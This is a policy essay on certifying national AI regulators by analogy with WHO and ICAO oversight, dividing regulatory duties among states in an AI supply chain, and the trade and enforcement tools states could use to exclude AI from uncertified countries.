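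In December 2018, Tanzania became the first African country confirmed at level 3, after WHO had required its authorities to make a number of changes. WHO did not assess one function, the batch-by-batch release of vaccines, because the assessment covered only medicines and imported vaccines. That omission was reasonable, but it shows that the result of a weakest-function rule depends on which functions the assessors examine. A country with a poor AI testing team would have an incentive to argue for a narrow scope.

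The method is also slow and demanding. A formal benchmarking can take two to five years, longer than a frontier model usually stays at the frontier. By the end of 2019, WHO had formally benchmarked 26 countries. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues put 50 of WHO's 194 members at level 3 or 4, 45 at level 2 and 99 at level 1, partly by estimating from older assessments. WHO publishes the names of regulators at the top two levels, most recently in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026). If about half the world's medicines regulators were at the lowest level after two decades of this work, an AI certifier should expect many more failures than passes at first.

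### What researchers can already measure

Nobody has audited an AI regulator in this way, but researchers produced two broad assessments in 2026 from public documents.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines the laws, guidance and strategies of places without a frontier developer. Its five researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, and recorded an absence only when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

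The survey found that 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six were binding, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 relied on self-assessment. The survey also listed 144 public bodies with some role in AI. Of the 31 that governments had created specifically for AI, only four had enforcement powers, including a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions had a body for evaluating models, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

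The survey records which powers a body holds, but not whether it has the staff, budget or technical ability to use them. It can also underrate a regulator whose formal powers look weak. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it creates no enforceable duty. The researchers based their categories partly on EU law, which helps the EU look complete, and they didn't choose the jurisdictions at random.

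The World Internet Conference, a China-based international organization, assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from evidence available by 31 August 2026. They used the answers to rate each country on 22 indicators, with five tiers from S (highest) to D (lowest). The report counts the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

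The assessment distinguishes rules from practice better than the survey does. On the control of deployment, for example, a country that has a licensing rule but no record of using it gets a C. To reach the top two tiers, one of its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. Only five of the 24 countries met that requirement. Sixteen reached the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, but seven did so for the government's organization, resources and capacity to carry out its policies. Across categories, 51 per cent of the ratings for institutions were in the top two tiers, compared with 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation. ICAO found a similar gap between what states set up and what they do.

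The assessment covers a whole country, including its companies, so a country can reach the second-highest tier for adversarial testing because its developers publish their own test results, even if it has no regulator. An authority gets the same credit for restricting a foreign chatbot as for stopping a national champion. None of the 130 questions is about who can dismiss the head of a regulator or whether officials own shares in AI companies, so the results are little help in judging independence.

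The evidence has other limits. A "no" may mean only that the researchers couldn't find a document, which penalises secretive governments and those with poor websites. Researchers mainly at institutions in Beijing wrote the report, which assesses China among other countries, and Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu contributed to it. But the report publishes its criteria, so others can check its judgments, and it avoids ranking countries overall.

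### An audit of two fictional states

Suppose two states apply for a certificate. Lexia has an excellent AI law, but its regulator has few technical experts. Technia has a superb testing institute that can't compel a laboratory to do anything. An assessor scores both states out of ten on each of the criteria above, and the pass mark is an average of 7.

| Criterion | Lexia | Technia |
|---|---|---|
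| Legal powers | 10 | **2** |
| Technical staff | **2** | 10 |
| Access to models and computing power | 7 | 8 |
| Inspections and tests performed | 6 | 9 |
| Violations found and corrected | 5 | 5 |
| Appointment and removal of leaders | 9 | 9 |
| Funding | 8 | 9 |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | 9 | 9 |
| Ability to stop a nationally important firm | 7 | **2** |
| **Average** | **7.0** | **7.0** |

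Both states pass. Suppose that a laboratory in each is about to release a model that can help an amateur break into a power grid's control systems. Lexia's regulator demands the safety file and receives 600 pages. The regulator's two engineers don't notice that the company tested the model without the software tools its customers will have, so they approve the release. Technia's testers discover the danger within days and warn the laboratory, but it releases the model anyway.

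Averages mislead here because the regulator has to find the danger *and* be able to act on it. The chance that it prevents the release is a product:

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(\text{danger found}) \times P(\text{release stopped once danger is found})$$

If Lexia finds 10 per cent of such dangers and can stop 95 per cent of the releases it objects to, it prevents 9.5 per cent of the dangers. If Technia finds 90 per cent and can stop 10 per cent, it prevents 9 per cent. A third state that manages 60 per cent at each step prevents 36 per cent, about four times as many as either. Yet that state would fail if it scored 6 on every criterion in the table, because its average would be 6.

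Requiring a minimum of 5 on each criterion would reverse these results. Lexia would fail on staff, Technia would fail on legal powers and on its ability to stop an important firm, and the third state would pass. This requirement is close to WHO's weakest-function rule. It would also help keep the certifier from relying on the wrong evidence, since Lexia would look better than it is in a survey of legal powers, as would Technia in an index that gave credit for published test results.

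Minimum scores have a political drawback. When scores are averaged, a government gains little by disputing any one of them, but under a system of minimums Lexia's diplomats would put all their effort into getting its 2 for staff raised to a 5. The assessor should therefore publish the evidence behind any score near the minimum, and a second team should score it separately. The certifier should also set minimums only for criteria where failure can defeat the whole system, as WHO does by marking some items as critical, because otherwise a country might lose its certificate over a late annual report.

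The two states would need different remedies. Technia's parliament could give the institute legal powers in a single law, if it were willing to confront the laboratories. Lexia might need years to recruit and train enough testers. In the meantime, it could borrow testers from Technia, and the certifier could give it a temporary certificate that lasted as long as they stayed.

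## Which state should answer for an AI system?

An assessor can judge a regulator only after establishing which activities the regulator is responsible for. This is easy for an airline that flies its own aircraft from its home airport. It is much harder for an AI service whose developer, servers, seller and users are in four different countries, because each government could reasonably assume that another was checking the service. Governments took decades to deal with a similar problem with leased aircraft.

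### How states share responsibility for a flight

Suppose that a Kenyan airline flies from Nairobi to Paris in an American-designed airliner registered in Ireland.

The United States is the State of Design. The FAA approved the aircraft type, and if it later finds that the type needs a repair or a change to stay safe, it must tell the states that have registered aircraft of that type. Brazil's *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022) stresses that this duty doesn't cover the manufacturer's other manuals and service bulletins. Airlines get those on commercial terms, even though many States of Registry require airlines to follow them.

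Ireland is the State of Registry, responsible for this aircraft. It issues or validates the certificate of airworthiness and the crew's licences, and approves the maintenance programme. When a safety instruction arrives from the United States, Ireland must either adopt it or assess it and take action. Rules published by EASA require some owners and independent maintenance staff to report a dangerous fault within 72 hours to both the authority in the State of Registry and the holder of the design approval.

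Kenya is the State of the Operator. It licenses the airline, approves its training and limits its crews' working hours. If a Dutch airline sells seats on the flight under its own flight number, Kenya still supervises it, because responsibility depends on which airline operates the flight, according to ICAO (2005).

France can search the aircraft when it lands and inspect its certificates. French officials can also keep a damaged aircraft on the ground, but they must tell Ireland immediately, and Ireland decides whether it is fit to fly. Every state along the route must ensure that the aircraft follows local flight rules.

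### Leased aircraft and Article 83 bis

Ireland has the most awkward job. Its officials have to supervise the maintenance of an aircraft that may hardly ever return to Ireland during a long lease, and they have to vouch for pilots who live in Nairobi. *Lease, Charter and Interchange of Aircraft* (Stewart, 1981) reports that by about 1980, more than a third of ICAO's members had responsibilities on one side or the other of such leases. Stewart was an FAA lawyer who took part in the negotiations over what to do about them.

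ICAO already let a State of Registry delegate its work to the State of the Operator, but only as "a matter of practical convenience", and the State of Registry kept the legal duty. If Kenyan inspectors missed a cracked wing on an Irish-registered aircraft operated by a Kenyan airline, Ireland was still responsible, and other countries could still insist on Irish certificates.

Article 83 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention that ICAO's Assembly approved in 1980, lets one state transfer the duty itself to another. Ireland is then "relieved of responsibility" for whatever it has transferred. The transfer takes effect for other states once ICAO has registered and published the agreement, or once Ireland or Kenya has notified them directly. The aircraft also carries a certified summary of the agreement, so that an inspector in Paris can see which authority to call.

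A state can transfer only four kinds of duty to another state: enforcing the rules of flight, licensing radios, certifying airworthiness and licensing crews. Each transfer requires an agreement. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015) recommends such agreements mainly for long "dry" leases, in which the airline hires an aircraft without a crew.

*Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* (Vaugeois, 2026) lists an assessment of the other state among the preparations for an agreement. Afterwards, Ireland still has to monitor Kenya's oversight, and Kenya can't pass the work on to anyone else without Irish consent. Each agreement therefore involves a small, private version of jurisdictional certification, in which one state judges another's regulator before relying on it. According to *Aircraft Repossession Under Leasing Arrangements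 Pursuant to Article 83bis Chicago Convention*, companies often use these agreements for leases in countries where lessors and financiers would otherwise hesitate to do business.

Governments were slow to take up the article, which came into force only in 1997. By March 2005, just 114 agreements involving 34 states were in force under it. ICAO had registered 365 agreements by October 2015, and the article now has 182 parties. ICAO has no authority to review whether the agreements make sense.

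### Four states behind one medical service

Suppose a developer in state A trains a general-purpose AI model and runs it on rented servers in state B. A firm in state C pays for access and builds the model into a service that advises patients living in state D on their symptoms and doses of medicine.

| State | Closest aviation role | What it can see | Whom it can compel | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
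| A, development | State of Design | Training records, test results and unreleased versions | The developer and its staff | The model's release and the developer's supply of it |
| B, hosting | State of Registry, but only loosely | Who rents the chips, how much computing they use and how secure the data centre is | The data centre's operator | Copies running in B, until the developer moves them |
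| C, deployment | State of the Operator | The service's design, records and complaints | The medical firm | Sales of the service in every country |
| D, use | The state where an aircraft lands | Harm to patients, and the service's answers to test questions | Local hospitals, app stores and payment companies | Most use of the service in D |

B is a poor match for the State of Registry. An aircraft has a single State of Registry, which vouches for it. A developer can run copies of a model in B and three other countries at once, and move them within hours. B has only let someone rent chips there. No state vouches for each copy of the model, so A and C have to divide most of the work that a State of Registry would do.

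Suppose the service starts recommending overdoses of a painkiller for small children. Hospitals in D see the first poisoned patients but can't tell what went wrong. C's regulator can demand the firm's records, and might find that its software reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, which makes each dose about 2.2 times the correct one. If the firm's software is sound, A's regulator has to examine the model. A fault in the model may also affect services in other countries that C's regulator has no knowledge of. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* makes a similar point about dangerous abilities. Every product built on a model inherits them, but they may not be visible from any one product.

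The duties could be divided like this:

| Duty | State in charge | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A for the model's dangerous abilities; C for the accuracy of the medical advice | D tries out the service with invented patients |
| Security | A for protecting the model's parameters wherever they are stored | B inspects the data centre; C checks the protection of patients' records |
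| Monitoring | C for bad medical advice; A for misuse that shows up across many customers | D collects reports from doctors |
| Incident reporting | C, whose firm reports to C, D and the developer within a fixed time | A warns every state where firms use the model |
| Withdrawal | C for the service; A for the model | D blocks the service at home; B disconnects the servers if the developer refuses to act |

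C has to test the service even if A has tested the model thoroughly, because a model that won't help anyone make a weapon can still often get children's doses wrong. D shouldn't have to wait for A or C before blocking a service that is hurting people. French officials can hold an aircraft until Ireland has decided, but some patients in D may still reach a blocked service over the internet, so A and C need to act quickly as well.

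D also needs a single regulator to contact. ICAO's 2005 study warned of a "cascade of States", each with a share of the responsibility, and argued that every flight should have a clear point of contact. Here, the point of contact should be C's regulator, which would have to answer D's questions even if the fault came from A or B.

This division would also make certification easier. B's regulator would need people who can inspect data centres, but not people who can test for biological weapons. ICAO likewise leaves inapplicable questions out of a state's score. A certificate should specify which role a state is fit to perform, or D might rely on B for tests that B never claimed to do.

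One state's loss of its certificate could still disrupt trade between the others in the chain. Trager and colleagues would extend import bans to products built on uncertified AI, so D would have to ban the medical service if A lost its certificate, even if C's regulator were excellent. The firm in C would therefore have a strong reason to choose a developer from a certified state.

### If another firm changes the model

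Suppose a company in a fifth state, E, fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on medical records and sells the altered version to the firm in C. A's test results may no longer apply to that version. An airline that modifies an aircraft must meet airworthiness requirements that the State of Registry accepts. E's regulator should have a similar power over the altered model and require new tests of anything the extra training could have affected. A would remain responsible for faults in the original.

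E can't do this well without knowing what A found. In aviation, the State of Design has to pass on essential safety information, while much of the rest depends on contracts. An AI agreement should require dangerous test results and known ways around the model's safeguards to be shared, because a fine-tuning company might not pay for information that would delay its product.

State A keeps some control if the developer fine-tunes the model on its own servers at a customer's request. It loses nearly all control if the developer has published the model's parameters.

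### If the developer moves

The developer might instead move from A to state F. When an aircraft changes registers, the new state may treat the old certificate as full or partial evidence that the aircraft is airworthy. F could accept A's tests in the same way. But A's regulator has years of files and officials who know the model, and F's may have neither. A should hand over its files and remain responsible until F has formally accepted the job and the other states have been told, as they are under Article 83 bis. If only the head office moves and the researchers stay, A should keep the responsibility because it still has legal power over them.

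Moving the servers out of B is simpler, since A and C keep their duties. The new host only has to take over inspecting the data centre, which the two governments can arrange in advance. Aviation has managed far more unusual handovers. In 1979 and early 1980, the American airline Braniff flew British and French Concordes between Washington and Dallas. The registration changed flight by flight, and Stewart describes ground staff in Washington replacing the European registration marks with American ones. The FAA saw no safety problem, because the authorities of the three countries were cooperating closely.

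### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign companies

The EU's AI Act can apply to companies in A and C whether or not those states regulate them. Article 2 covers providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if people use their system's output in the EU. For example, it covers a clinic in C that uses AI to read scans for a hospital in D.

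If D is an EU member and A, B and C are not, the Act's main roles work out as follows:

| Role | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The developer in A for the model; the firm in C for the service |
| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes | A hospital in D that uses the service, but not a patient at home |
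| Importer | Is based in the EU and puts a system on the EU market under a foreign company's name | A company in D that brings in C's service, if there is one |
| Authorized representative | Is based in the EU and has a foreign provider's written mandate to carry out certain duties for it | A representative for the developer and, if the service is high-risk, one for the firm in C |

The developer must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it. If the model belongs to the Act's strictest class, the developer must also evaluate it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If the Act classes the medical service as high-risk, the firm in C must assess it before sale once the high-risk rules apply. Under the same rules, an importer must check that the firm has done so, and a hospital must monitor the service and have competent people oversee it. The company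 that owns the servers in B has no role of its own under the Act unless it also supplies or uses the AI.

The developer can't avoid the Act just by selling to a firm in C and ignoring where the product goes next. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the developer counts as the model's provider in the EU unless it has clearly excluded that market. If it has excluded the EU, the firm in C becomes the provider of the model as well as of the service.

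The same guidelines are weaker on fine-tuning. As a rule of thumb, a company that alters a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, that means more than $10^{25}$. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that. The Act has a better rule for high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies such a system, however much computing power it uses, or if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

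An authorized representative gives European officials someone to question and to get documents from, and must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. But it probably can't repair a model, and EU officials have no right to enter a laboratory in A. Their strongest threat is to order the model off the EU market, which works only on companies that want to be in that market.

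Smaller states have less leverage over AI developers. The survey of middle powers describes them as governing models made by companies they "cannot license or tax", and most of the duties they impose fall on local users and sellers of AI. Their prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. The survey also reports a disagreement about whether these countries benefit from the EU's rules. One view is that they may not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full safety paperwork. The other is that they do, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more plausible for safeguards built in during training than for filters that a developer can switch off by country.

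If every country copied the EU, the developer in A would answer to dozens of regulators, most of them unable to inspect its laboratory. Aviation avoids much of this because states recognize each other's certificates and licences under Article 33. The AI Act lets the EU accept assessments of high-risk systems by testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with it, but the Act has no general procedure for relying on a foreign AI regulator.

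### Flags of convenience

If a company's home state has the main responsibility, the company has an incentive to choose an undemanding one. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with which they have little connection, a practice known as using flags of convenience. ICAO's 2005 study found two forms of it in aviation. Some owners register aircraft abroad for tax reasons, which needn't be dangerous if the two states agree on who inspects the aircraft. Others do it to escape economic or technical oversight, which ICAO called a major safety problem. According to ITF, the transport workers' federation, the EU began blacklisting airlines in 2006 partly "to root out" the practice.

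Large AI developers would find it hard to move because they have thousands of employees and enormous contracts for computing power, and their home governments would probably object. The risk is greater with small companies that fine-tune models or build products on them. ICAO heard of applicants for airline certificates that had only a "corporate skeleton", with foreign companies supplying the aircraft and crews. The medical firm in C could be little more than a registered address, with its model in A, its servers in B and its engineers elsewhere. C's regulator would then have nobody it could usefully compel to act.

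One remedy is to require a real connection with the home state. In the late 1970s, the United States began letting some foreign-controlled companies register aircraft there, but only if the aircraft did 60 per cent of their flying in the country. An AI firm's home could be the state where it bases the people who can change or withdraw its product. If they work in several countries, D could refuse the service until one of those countries accepts responsibility.

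Regulators also need to recognise a product after it changes hands. ICAO's *Flags of Convenience* (2009) describes a database that would identify each aircraft and record its ownership history, even when its registration marks changed. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a similar registry for AI chips. A registry of models would be harder to keep, because even slight fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a simple digital fingerprint would no longer match. Companies would have to declare which model they started from, and lying about it would have to be an offence.

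Since November 2008, ICAO has also required destination states to have surveillance programmes for foreign airlines, including ramp inspections. Similarly, D's regulator could test the medical service every month without asking C's permission. If services from C kept failing, the certifier would have good reason to examine C's regulator. Withdrawing C's certificate would hurt honest firms there too, but it would make C a much less attractive place to register.

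In 2009 ICAO said that its measures had reduced the threat from flags of convenience, though it gave no figures. The aircraft database was still in pilot testing. A planned register of airline operating certificates had been delayed for lack of money, although its first phase was expected to cost only $82,000 for hardware and software, plus a project manager. The register would help states supervise IATA's members, and IATA agreed to support the first phase.

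## How could states keep out AI from uncertified countries?

A foreign airline can't carry passengers to a country without landing there, so the government can exclude it at the airport. AI has no single point of entry. People buy it inside machines, install it as an app, use it on a website, rent it from a local cloud company, or download a model's parameters and run them at home. A government that wanted to close its market would need several measures, each acting at a different point:

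| Measure | Who acts | How people get round it | Main cost to the excluding state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sale or import | Market regulator, with customs for goods | Relabelling; selling through a local company | Higher prices and fewer products |
| Government purchasing rule | Procurement and security officials | Contractors don't notice or disclose what their suppliers use | Agencies lose useful tools; contractors spend time on checks |
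| App-store removal | A regulator, through Apple and Google | Copies already installed; the website; a foreign store account | Users lose a convenient service |
| Duties on cloud companies and providers of online model access | Communications or AI regulator | Foreign hosts; altered and renamed models | Local providers lose customers |
| Network blocking | A court or regulator, through internet providers | Virtual private networks, which route traffic through another country | Lawful material disappears too; officials gain a tool for censorship |
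| Payment restrictions | Finance ministry, through banks and card companies | Resellers; cryptocurrency; free services | Checks on lawful payments |
| Export controls on chips and cloud computing | Export-control agency | Smuggling; shell companies; renting chips in a third country | Lost sales and strained alliances |

Governments already use most of these measures against AI or other technology. But the restrictions described below target named companies or countries, mostly over espionage, data protection or military rivalry. None of them depends on whether a developer's home country has a competent AI regulator, so restrictions based on certification would need new legislation.

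### Bans on sale and import

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The power is meant for breaches of the Act and serious risks from a model, so the Commission would struggle to use it against a compliant developer just because it distrusted the developer's home regulator. A provider also can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

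The American rule on connected vehicles is a closer precedent, because it excludes software according to who controls the developer. The rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, bans passenger cars whose automated-driving or communications software comes from companies tied to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare that they comply and keep supporting records for ten years. The department dropped a plan to make them submit full lists of software components, and it exempted most open-source software. The rule's effect will be hard to measure, because a 100 per cent tariff was already keeping out Chinese electric cars.

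Physical products are easier to stop when they need approval before sale. Since December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission has banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and of Chinese-made consumer routers, according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI firm DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). In July 2026 it also voted to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies. It was due to vote on 29 October on refusing tests by all Chinese laboratories, which tested 82 per cent of American electronics in 2025. A country that rejects so many foreign tests has to find other laboratories to do them.

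### Government purchasing

Governments can most easily exclude AI from their own offices, because they are the customer there. In February 2025 Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices, and that July the Czech Republic banned its public administration from using DeepSeek's services, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

The US Department of Homeland Security went further in an order that took effect on 24 July 2026 but wasn't published until 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. They must also remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes parallel orders for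 defence and intelligence agencies as narrower. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can request exceptions, for example for critical functions, and that the department will review the order every year. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

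The civilian order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that national security officials have also worried about Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, which are open-weight models too. An agency that gave up DeepSeek could switch to Qwen unless another rule prevented it. Withdrawing a country's certificate would close this gap by covering every developer there, including new ones and careful ones.

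The Pentagon had already used the same procurement law to exclude an American company's models. It barred Anthropic's Claude in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that the law allows a supplier to be excluded even if it has no bad motives. In August a California court had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, made under a law that defines risk more narrowly. Foreign governments might reasonably want an AI trade law to make the loss of a certificate the only ground for exclusion, so that ministers couldn't use the law in unrelated disputes.

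### App stores, cloud companies, networks and payments

DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores on 29 January 2025, while the privacy watchdog was still asking whether it met the rules (ANSA, *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores*, 2025). South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February, but people who already had the app could keep using it (Fortune, 2025). DW reported that the suspension would last until the app complied with local law. Downloads resumed that April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The suspension therefore seems to have put effective pressure on a company that wanted to return, even though many users kept access.

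A model can remain available after a state removes its app. In early 2025 American officials discussed limiting access to DeepSeek's models through US cloud companies, many of which already offered them, according to PhoneArena's *If you're working for the US government, you might be soon banned*. Hosting a model in the United States can keep customers' data out of China, which addresses the main privacy complaint, but it doesn't show how the developer tested the model or whether anyone supervised the testing. A certification scheme would therefore have to cover locally hosted copies too, and cloud companies would need a way to recognise uncertified models after someone had altered and renamed them.

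Users can also bypass cloud companies by running models themselves. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that free tools let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no provider can monitor them. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The figure includes suspected cases and concerns employers' bans rather than national ones, but it does suggest that a ban with no good alternative leads some people to use banned tools secretly. Gomes expects a government to be able to monitor more users if it offers them subsidised, monitored access to other models. The subsidy would add to the cost of exclusion, particularly for poor countries that depend on free models.

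Network blocking, in which a state requires internet providers to filter traffic, would reach foreign websites that no local company hosts. Italy's action against DeepSeek, which some reports called a nationwide block, was a milder measure that ordered a stop to the processing of Italians' data. A block would stop casual users, but determined ones could still get through with a virtual private network, and a democracy may not want to build a national filter for this purpose.

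Restricting payments is less intrusive. A 2006 American law requires banks and card companies to try to block payments to illegal gambling websites, and governments could do the same for paid subscriptions to uncertified models. This would hurt developers that depend on foreign business customers, but it would not stop people from using free chatbots or downloaded models.

### Chips and rented computing

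Export controls restrict the developer instead of its customers. Trager and colleagues model their proposed chip restrictions on existing controls on weapons technology. Countries that take part in those controls share information about risky exports and follow a "no undercut" policy, under which one member doesn't sell what another has refused to sell. Without such a policy, an uncertified country could change suppliers.

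The United States came close to a worldwide system of conditional access in January 2025. Its AI diffusion framework put countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most countries faced limits on quantity, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy almost none. Countries in the middle tier could raise their limits by signing security agreements with Washington. The framework sorted countries by alliance and security rather than by how well they regulated AI. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework. One reason it gave was that the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The framework therefore produced no evidence about whether governments would change their policies to get more chips.

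The older restrictions on China, from October 2022 and October 2023, outlasted the framework, though in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing some licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that these controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through a third country, or stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

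Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do. But a customer that one company refuses can divide its work among several others, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such checks would need coordination between providers. Software has identified AI training on shared computers with 95 per cent accuracy by measuring things such as power use and network traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

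Chip controls raise a developer's costs but don't necessarily stop it. DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model, in January 2025 despite the controls. Chip controls also strain diplomatic relations. In June 2026 the United States was delaying the blacklisting of DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid tension with Beijing, according to unnamed sources cited in Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). A government that hesitates to blacklist a country's companies might hesitate even more to enforce a certifier's verdict against the whole country.

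### A car designed with uncertified AI

The hardest rule to enforce in the IAIO proposal by Trager and colleagues is a ban on importing goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, even if the goods themselves contain no AI. That wording could eventually cover almost all manufactured goods, because engineers everywhere are starting to design with AI. Elsewhere the proposal applies the ban only to "relevant AI products", which would cover a translation app or a household robot.

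Suppose a car arrives at a port in a certified country. Its driver-assistance system contains a model from an uncertified country. One of the car maker's suppliers also used that model to design a lighter steel brake bracket, and the seat maker used it to write emails to customers.

A customs officer can check who is importing a car, where the manufacturer assembled it and whether its papers are in order. With expert help and the manufacturer's cooperation, she might be able to identify the AI model in its driver-assistance system. She can't identify the model that helped design a steel bracket in the car. Laboratories can sometimes tell from isotopes where cotton grew, but no test of the steel shows which model suggested the bracket's shape. The supplier may also have changed the design and tested it as thoroughly as any other. In that case, the bracket is no more dangerous than one an engineer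 drew by hand, and banning it would take business away from the uncertified developer without protecting drivers.

The officer would have to rely on evidence from the importer, of which there are three main kinds:

| Evidence | What the car maker provides | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A signed statement that neither it nor its suppliers used uncertified AI | Who is liable if the statement is false | The signer may not know |
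| Provenance records | The model, version and date behind each design | Which models engineers recorded using | Engineers can leave out a model that they ran on their own computers |
| Chain-of-custody audit | Access for outside auditors to each supplier in turn | Whether records agree with software, bills and interviews | Very expensive, and still dependent on what suppliers kept |

Declarations are the cheapest method, and American procurement already depends on them. Under the DeepSeek order, contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors used its products, and report any they find within three business days. The inquiry doesn't require an audit, only a search for information in their possession, and Inside Government Contracts (2023) observed that the regulations don't define what that includes. The order's phrase "developed using" is also unclear.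 It might cover a program for which someone used DeepSeek to write ten lines of code, and a contractor may have no record of that.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic caused further confusion. Mondaq's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* reports that different offices sent contractors certification forms with different scopes and deadlines, and that some large contractors wrote their own versions for subcontractors. An international scheme would at least need one form with one definition of "use".

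Even honest declarations become unreliable in a long supply chain. Suppose that a car maker has 200 suppliers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having used uncertified AI without realising it. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of them has is:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

The car maker's declaration would then be false about 87 per cent of the time, even though nobody had lied. Larger penalties would make companies check more carefully. An American executive order of June 2026 moves toward this for imports generally. It calls for importers to keep a minimum of domestic assets or bonds and to remain in "good standing", according to Textiles and Trade's *Executive Order 14411 of June 3, 2026 Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026). But officials can't penalise a false declaration until they discover it is false.

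Provenance records would help most when engineers use a model over the internet, because auditors can compare the records with the provider's bills and logs. Timber auditors can also compare how much certified wood a sawmill bought with how much it sold. If the mill sold more certified wood than it bought, it mixed in wood from somewhere else. This check wouldn't work for AI, because a model's answer isn't used up, and a single answer from an uncertified model can shape a million brackets.

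Rules about design and manufacturing tools can work if only a few companies control the tools. In 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to foreign-made chips that depended on American equipment or software. The few factories that could make the most advanced chips needed American suppliers to keep running. But nobody can cut off an engineer's access to an AI model that the engineer has already downloaded. States would do better to limit the import rule to AI services and to AI that runs inside a product. They could also require design records for safety-critical parts such as car brakes, but use those records to investigate failures rather than to block imports.

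### Would exclusion survive WTO law?

An excluded country could challenge these bans at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO agreements generally forbid members to treat one member's goods or services worse than another's. They also restrict favouring domestic products, though for services, a state's duties depend more on the commitments it has made. Excluding AI by country looks like discrimination, so the excluding state would have to justify it.

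Trager and colleagues explain how states could justify such restrictions under trade law. They assume that trade law covers AI, though they concede that this is debatable. The agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as states don't use them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Both agreements also have exceptions for essential security interests. A third agreement, on technical barriers to trade, permits safety rules and relies heavily on international standards, which the IAIO could write.

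A state that relies on the exception for life and health must pass a "necessity test". The judges weigh the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect it, and how far it restricts trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that the danger to human life would justify severe restrictions, and that controls based on agreed standards would probably pass if they reduced the risk.

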